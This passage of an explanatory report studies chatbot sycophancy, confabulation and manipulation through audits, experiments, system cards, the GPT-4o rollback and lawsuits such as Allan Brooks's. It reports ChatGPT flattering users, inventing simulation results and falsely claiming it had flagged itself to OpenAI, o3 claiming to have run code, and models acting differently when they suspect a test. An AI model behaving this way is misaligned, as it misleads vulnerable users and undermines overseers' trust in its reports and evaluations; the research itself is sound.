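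The instruction to persuade made framing 18.4 percentage points more common and reduced invitations to reflect by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. Replies without that instruction already contained plenty of argument.

Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common in those replies. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that such support could validate harmful beliefs. The user's style mattered much less than the topic, and logical appeal remained the most common technique whether the simulated user argued, vented or asked for facts.

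### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

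- Reality distortion: the chatbot could leave the user with a false belief, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It was rarer for value judgement distortion and action distortion, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000 for each. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations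 a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Rates differed widely by subject, which an average over all conversations does not show. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A woman asking whether to stop her blood-pressure drug is therefore in one of the riskier groups.

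The 0.076% figure also leaves out most ordinary sycophancy. On the rating scale, failing to correct a small error is mild and validating a questionable belief is moderate. Only confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is "severe", so extreme sycophancy and confabulation fall in the same category.

The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so "moderate" and "severe" count as a match.

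#### Agreement and invention

To find out how the chatbot distorted reality, Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion into 132 clusters. A model summarized each cluster and identified the mechanisms. The most common was sycophantic validation, followed by "false precision", meaning unwarranted detail about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. The researchers conclude that the distortion came more from validation and false confidence than from invention.

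This supports the rival view that agreement causes most of the harm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. False precision is a kind of confabulation, since a chatbot that tells someone there is an 85% chance her ex-boyfriend still loves her has made up the number. If false precision is counted that way, confabulation was the second most common mechanism. A cluster could also have more than one mechanism, and the separate totals do not show how often validation and confabulation occurred together.

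Fabrication is also harder to detect than flattery. A model reading a transcript can easily detect that a chatbot called a user's theory brilliant, but it may not detect that a plausible clinical trial is fictitious unless it looks the trial up. The audit therefore probably misses a larger share of persuasive fabrications than of unpersuasive ones.

Many of the conversations resembled delusional spirals. Users asked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and users built further claims on the answer. Users rarely tested their beliefs against reality. In most clusters, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

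The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these people had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Regretful users typically said things like "it wasn't me".

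Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But researchers cannot tell from a transcript what the person would have believed without the chatbot, so some of the false beliefs may have come from elsewhere.

#### What users liked

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and in those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users who had acted against their values gave much lower ratings than average, but this is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of these cases from expressions of regret.

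Most people who had come to believe something false did not know it, and they rated the chatbot favorably. Williams and colleagues had to assume such ratings when they wrote instructions for their simulated users. But the real ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

Anthropic does not train directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so Sharma's team also tested one of its reward models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to score them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share that were disempowering, so the reward model neither favored such replies, as users apparently did, nor filtered them out.

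Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. We would expect such a rise if more capable models make sycophancy more harmful, but there are other explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Also, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to give technical conversations bad ratings, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

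### Whether manipulative tactics work

An audit can count manipulative tactics but cannot show which succeed. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both how often the model used such tactics and whether they worked, in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They describe manipulation as deliberately undermining a person's reasoning, so it always does "process harm". It does "outcome harm" only if it changes the person's beliefs or actions to their disadvantage.

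Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive. Both versions were set up to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

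Another model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and maligning other groups. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the model was given a goal but not told to manipulate.

The researchers then looked at whether people's existing views grew stronger, whether they switched sides, and what they did. In principle, they could agree to sign a petition or consult an adviser. They could also give up or risk part of their bonus. The table shows the statistically significant differences:

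| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, manipulative version most effective | Goal-only version did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Manipulative version beat the other two groups |
| Agreed to act in principle | Both beat the cards | None | None |
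| Gave up or risked money | None | Both beat the cards | None |

In the policy conversations, using more than three times as many manipulative replies did not detectably increase persuasion. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned others or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to what participants did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

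The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore a poor predictor of how many people it will influence. It can still measure process harm, which Akbulut and colleagues think developers should prevent whether or not the tactics work.

The results for existing views come from people who started out neutral or on the model's side, much like the users of a sycophantic chatbot. In policy and finance, talking to the model strengthened their views more than reading one-sided cards did. A conversation can therefore persuade someone further even when they already agree, contrary to the strongest version of the rival view.

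In health, the subject closest to the blood-pressure example, the goal-only version strengthened views less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it repetitive and less engaging. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so even a large experiment in one country may not predict the effect elsewhere.

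### Whether sycophancy and confabulation are declining

Anthropic reports in its system cards that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates and flatters markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses. This increase may mean that training against flattery went a little too far.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate material that nobody had given it, or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. On factual questions answered from memory, it declined to answer less often than Mythos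 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

Claude Fable 5 had also ranked higher on knowledge than on caution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the model ranked first on an independent test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they could admit ignorance.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 25. A newer model answers 80 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to four. Only 17% of the answers the newer model attempts are wrong, compared with 33% for the older one. But when the newer model can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the older one. Users have good reason to trust the newer model more, although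 it is less likely to warn them when it lacks the answer. OpenAI warned of this situation in 2023.

Better recall also does not guarantee that a model will correct its user. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, up from about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Honesty on questions containing a false premise rose less, from 76.0% to 80.0%. These questions are closer than recall questions to the case of the woman who thinks that normal readings make her drug unnecessary.

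The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for factual errors than for bluffing. For sycophancy, Anthropic's comparison of its two Sonnet models is encouraging, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in one-sided advice among models released since 2024. Standard sycophancy tests may also miss the most targeted behaviour, since Williams and colleagues trained manipulative models that passed them.

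### Persuasion as a risk category

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Later that year, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. The experiments by Akbulut's team grew out of Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

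Anthropic's two thresholds both concern influence campaigns. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Tier 2 also requires the model to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

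To test for this, Anthropic has models run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it inflames divisions between social groups. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit posting, so the model has to adapt. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less safety training, because it wants to measure ability rather than willingness. The table shows median scores out of 32 at the hardest level:

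| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored in the range associated with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, and the company does not know whether the same campaigns would change real people's minds. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5.

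These scores show that Claude models have become better at running campaigns, which also requires planning, managing accounts and avoiding bans. The scores do not measure how much better the models have become at persuading one person in a conversation. The fully trained versions of Mythos 5.1 refused to take part in either scenario.

### Separate tests for the two halves of the claim

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds cover people who use a model to influence others. They leave out a chatbot that helps its user defend a mistake, because nobody has set out to mislead the user. Developers look for this behaviour with tests of sycophancy and honesty, which they run separately from tests of persuasion.

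The tests also often use different versions of the model. Anthropic measures campaign skill in a helpful-only version that the public cannot use, but measures honesty and sycophancy in fully trained models. Combining the two scores would not show how persuasive the public version is when it sides with a mistaken user. Akbulut's team measured manipulation and its effects together, but none of their eight tactics was flattery or agreement.

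Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, its scores will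 understate its sycophancy with real users.

Records of real use avoid most of this problem, and developers could search them for sycophancy and confabulation in the same conversation. They could sample conversations in which a user states a checkable falsehood, record whether the chatbot agrees, and verify any evidence it offers. They could then compare how often users say they have acted on the belief after plain agreement and after agreement backed by invented evidence. This comparison would not prove that the invented evidence led users to act, because users who were already more committed may have asked for more elaborate arguments. The sample would still show how often the two tendencies occur together, which the totals from Sharma's audit do not.

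## Reported incidents and lawsuits

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. In two accounts of the mistake, OpenAI explained how sycophancy grew in a product that 500 million people used each week. Lawsuits and press reports describe what happened to individual users around the same time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

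OpenAI admitted in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the details on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and more recent data.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

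A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while an answer that agrees with the user scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the user rating, the correction earns the higher total when w is below 0.5, and the agreement does when w is above 0.5. A developer can therefore make a model flatter users by giving more weight to a signal that is often useful.

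OpenAI said that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Jain's team similarly found that the effect of memory depended on the model.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company tested for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a release. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to win such ratings was likely to pass. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

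The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as a reason to delay.

Williams and colleagues had already shown with simulated users that training on thumbs-up ratings can produce harmful behaviour that standard tests miss. OpenAI's experience suggests that real ratings can have a similar effect, though the company changed several things at once and gave no figures for how often the model flattered people before or after. Its accounts cover T, the tendency to back or invent falsehoods, but not whether the update made the model more persuasive. OpenAI could come close to an experiment by comparing what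 users did before, during and after those few days, but neither account includes such a comparison.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, told NPR that he had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for about two years (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2025, he asked it to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, he spent more than 300 hours talking to it, about 14 a day, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that put the world's encryption at risk.

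These conversations took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so the update cannot explain them. OpenAI has not said which version it restored, but that version may have been close to the March 2025 GPT-4o, which Hackenburg's team found highly persuasive and, when told to use facts, often inaccurate.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Brooks's full transcript of more than a million words with his permission. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports Adler's findings and notes that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and the *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) quotes many of the messages, which his lawyers chose to support their case.

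#### Praise

When Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It told him that his questions were entering uncharted territory. Brooks theorized that numbers can "emerge" over time, and ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. Within a week it was urging him to buy a subscription so that they could work together almost like lab partners.

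Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed to measure flattery in one of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which contained more than 200 messages from the chatbot. The classifiers flagged 83.2% of those messages for over-validation, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* presents the last two figures as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but according to Adler's chart, the rates varied between conversations. The classifiers do not check facts, so they measure sycophancy but not confabulation.

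#### Invented results

Brooks was not satisfied with praise and kept asking for proof. ChatGPT told him it had run simulations and they had worked. It is unclear whether ChatGPT ran any code or only described doing so. It said the theory could break industry-standard encryption, and later said Brooks had already cracked 1024-bit keys.

ChatGPT then helped him write warnings to organizations including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn so that people would take him more seriously. When nobody replied, it told him that a national security agency was probably watching him. This explanation made the lack of a reply, which was evidence against the discovery, seem like evidence of its importance.

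#### Answers to his doubts

According to his lawyers, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

On 13 May Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. It answered that it was not, because he had written code that ran, corrected errors in it and dealt with practical problems on his Windows computer, none of which would happen in a story. Brooks may well have done all of this, but code can run without breaking any encryption. The argument was tailored to him and used plausible facts about his work to support a false conclusion.

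Six days later Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT conceded that his behaviour looked wild from the outside, but argued that his brother had not seen the work and that a deluded person would not ask for verification and expert opinion, as Brooks had. It also offered to write a simpler version of the story for his brother. The strong model in the blood-pressure example similarly drafts an answer to the doctor's objection.

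When he wondered whether he was deluded, ChatGPT argued that he wasn't. A chatbot that only echoed his latest message, like the bot in Chandra's model, would have agreed that he might be. ChatGPT may have treated his doubts as requests for reassurance. It may also have been staying consistent with what it had already written, as the chatbots in Mehta's logs tended to do.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Gemini is fluent too, so a fluent model does not necessarily confirm a false belief. But Gemini's conversation did not include weeks of earlier messages endorsing the claim, and ChatGPT might have given a similar answer in a new conversation with its memory turned off.

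#### False reports to OpenAI

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the discovery and later admitted that it had reinforced a false story. He then demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that staff would review the conversation. Both claims were false, as ChatGPT could not request such a review, which OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

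Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such feature, but he found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether it had added one. He had no emotional stake in the answer and knew far more than an ordinary user, so his reaction is some of the best evidence in this case that fluency makes confabulation harder to resist.

The false reports also resemble the false bookings by Williams's chatbot, since each chatbot described doing something its user wanted done. Whether ChatGPT deceived Brooks depends on whether it internally represented the claims as false, which the transcript cannot show.

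Brooks's lawyers treat ChatGPT's later apologies as a sign that it and OpenAI knew what was happening to him, but the apologies are poor evidence of this. By then Brooks believed that the chatbot had misled him, and a sycophantic chatbot would probably agree, whatever had caused its earlier replies. A human support agent at OpenAI wrote to Brooks that his experience went beyond typical hallucinations or errors and exposed a critical failure in the company's safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

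### Eugene Torres

*Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) summarizes the New York Times report on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant who asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT appeared to confirm the theory and told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It reportedly encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut himself off from family and friends, and he did so.

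Torres also asked whether he would fly if he jumped off the top of a 19-storey building fully believing he could. ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI article that does not name him. This reply needed no persuasive skill, since his question already suggested the answer. The advice about drugs is harder to class as agreement, unless he had already proposed the changes, which is unclear from Ha's summary.

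### Persuasion and invention without flattery

In the Brooks case, a chatbot flattered its user, invented evidence and made arguments in the same conversations. An experiment on Reddit and a test of another OpenAI model show that a model can invent things without flattering anyone.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Direct replies must dispute some part of the poster's view, so a chatbot could not succeed by just agreeing.

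*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalized replies also used the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

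For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Personal information added only about one percentage point, which is consistent with the results of much larger political experiments in the UK.

The comparison with humans is less reliable. People chose which posts to answer, whereas the researchers assigned the AI replies. The researchers also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. This rate may be lower because the total includes follow-up comments and posts that the analysis left out.

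The bots also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An invented identity can work like invented evidence, because it makes an opinion seem to come from experience. The influence was covert and the researchers intended it, so even the trickery account could count it as manipulation. But the researchers did not compare comments with and without a false identity, so nobody knows how much the false identities contributed to the deltas. After the experiment became public, Reddit made formal legal demands against the researchers.

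In the other test, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release. It published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it defended them, and in one case it said it had run the code on its own laptop.

A sycophantic model would normally have backed down when challenged. Transluce suggested several possible reasons why this model didn't, including that it could no longer see the private reasoning behind its earlier answers. It would then have had to guess how it had reached them, which would make its defence a further confabulation. ChatGPT could have defended Brooks's discovery for a similar reason, since a model may justify its earlier messages simply because they are in the conversation.

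### The lawsuits

Brooks's suit is one of seven that Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed in California on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law Project says that some of the suits concern suicides and others people who survived delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, in a statement reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. The company added that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards real-world support.

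In another of the seven suits, Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT's flattery about his theory of faster-than-light travel helped push him into a psychotic episode. According to Olson's (2025) opinion column *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, ChatGPT called the theory one of the most robust ever proposed.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated" everything Adam said, and also alleges that it gave him instructions. OpenAI replied that the family had quoted parts of the chats without enough context, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

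In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that the chatbot was God, and that he eventually attempted suicide. In the logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he told it he was worried about being delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

Florida's Attorney General, whose office enforces the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, has also sued. The complaint, filed in June 2026, seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to people in Florida. It alleges that his conduct was reckless and wilful and disregarded the risk to human life.

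In an early ruling in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge decided on 3 February whether to coordinate the separate suits. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

The complaints need careful reading even where they quote real messages. Brooks's lawyers, for example, credit OpenAI's "own research" with findings about sycophancy and personal conflict that match those of Cheng's team at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They also blame several features of ChatGPT, including flattery, memory, human-like language and the lack of warnings, so a court could find for Brooks without deciding how much each contributed.

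### Whether agreement would have been enough

On the rival view, these people needed only a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. Alex Taylor's case fits this view well. Taylor, 35, had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, and came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Nolan reports that when Taylor told ChatGPT he planned violence, its first replies seemed to encourage his delusions and anger. Its safety filters then activated, and it urged him to get help. Police shot him dead later that day, 25 April 2025, when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Nothing in Nolan's report suggests that ChatGPT needed elaborate arguments to keep him convinced.

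In the Raine family's account, too, validation comes first. The instructions they allege the chatbot gave Adam could also have done harm, but through the information they contained rather than by changing what he believed. His case therefore provides little evidence about persuasive skill.

Irwin's case is less clear. The alleged cause is flattery, but ranking his theory among the most robust ever proposed is also a false statement about physics. The praise was probably more convincing because ChatGPT can discuss physics fluently. A friend with no scientific training could have praised the theory as warmly without making it seem credible.

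Brooks's case is the hardest to reconcile with the rival view. He repeatedly asked for proof and considered that he might be wrong, and ChatGPT answered with invented results and arguments based on details of his life. Lines also voiced doubts, and ChatGPT allegedly persisted. Both men gave the chatbot a chance to agree that they were deluded, so a tendency to agree with the user's latest message cannot explain what it did.

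Small differences in how convincing each reply is can matter a lot when a user keeps checking. Suppose a user asks for 50 reality checks and will leave the first time an answer fails to satisfy him. If each answer has a 90% chance of satisfying him, he has about a 0.5% chance of still believing at the end. If each has a 99% chance, he has about a 61% chance. Persuasive skill can therefore matter more as a conversation goes on if the user might leave at any point. In Chandra's model, it matters less in very long conversations because the user never leaves or checks anything elsewhere.

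The figures are made up, and Brooks may have been easier to reassure than his questions suggest. He accepted ChatGPT's results for weeks without having an expert test them. A short "yes, it's real" might have reassured him just as well each time, and the transcripts can't rule this out because ChatGPT rarely answered him briefly. But the case shows a model defending a false belief with invented evidence and tailored arguments, without researchers telling it to.

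### Prior illness, rates and missing comparisons

Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* raises the possibility that chatbots attract people who are already ill. Brooks had no known history of illness, but that is true by definition of anyone having a first episode.

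Even a detailed medical history may not show whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who developed delusions while using ChatGPT and recovered after treatment in hospital. Her psychiatrist later stopped her antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became delusional again. The chatbot, the change of drugs and the lost sleep could each have contributed. Pierre and colleagues say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness made worse.

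A prior illness would not clear the chatbot of responsibility, because a person close to a breakdown might have avoided it if the chatbot had questioned his beliefs. Williams's experiment showed that training can teach a model to single out such people. If only a small group is susceptible, average effects in experiments on the general public will understate the danger to that group and overstate it for everyone else.

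Reported cases are not a reliable measure of how many people are affected, because they include only those that someone noticed and made public. By October 2025, researchers had counted at least 17 reported delusional spirals, according to Nolan. Santa Clara University reports that OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

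Many of these users would have been ill anyway. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. ChatGPT's users were about a tenth of the world's population, so at the average rate, about 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect. To find out how many more people fall ill because of chatbots, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not use them, or who use more and less sycophantic versions.

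Adler has warned that AI companies are more likely to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Plaintiffs have an incentive to publish material that reflects badly on the companies, and OpenAI filed the full Raine transcripts under seal. Researchers with a complete log could send the user's messages to another model and see whether it challenged the delusion earlier. They would learn less about what the user would have done, because his later messages depended on the original replies. If ChatGPT had told Brooks in the first week that his theory was wrong, he might never have written to the National Security Agency, or he might have looked for a chatbot that agreed with him.
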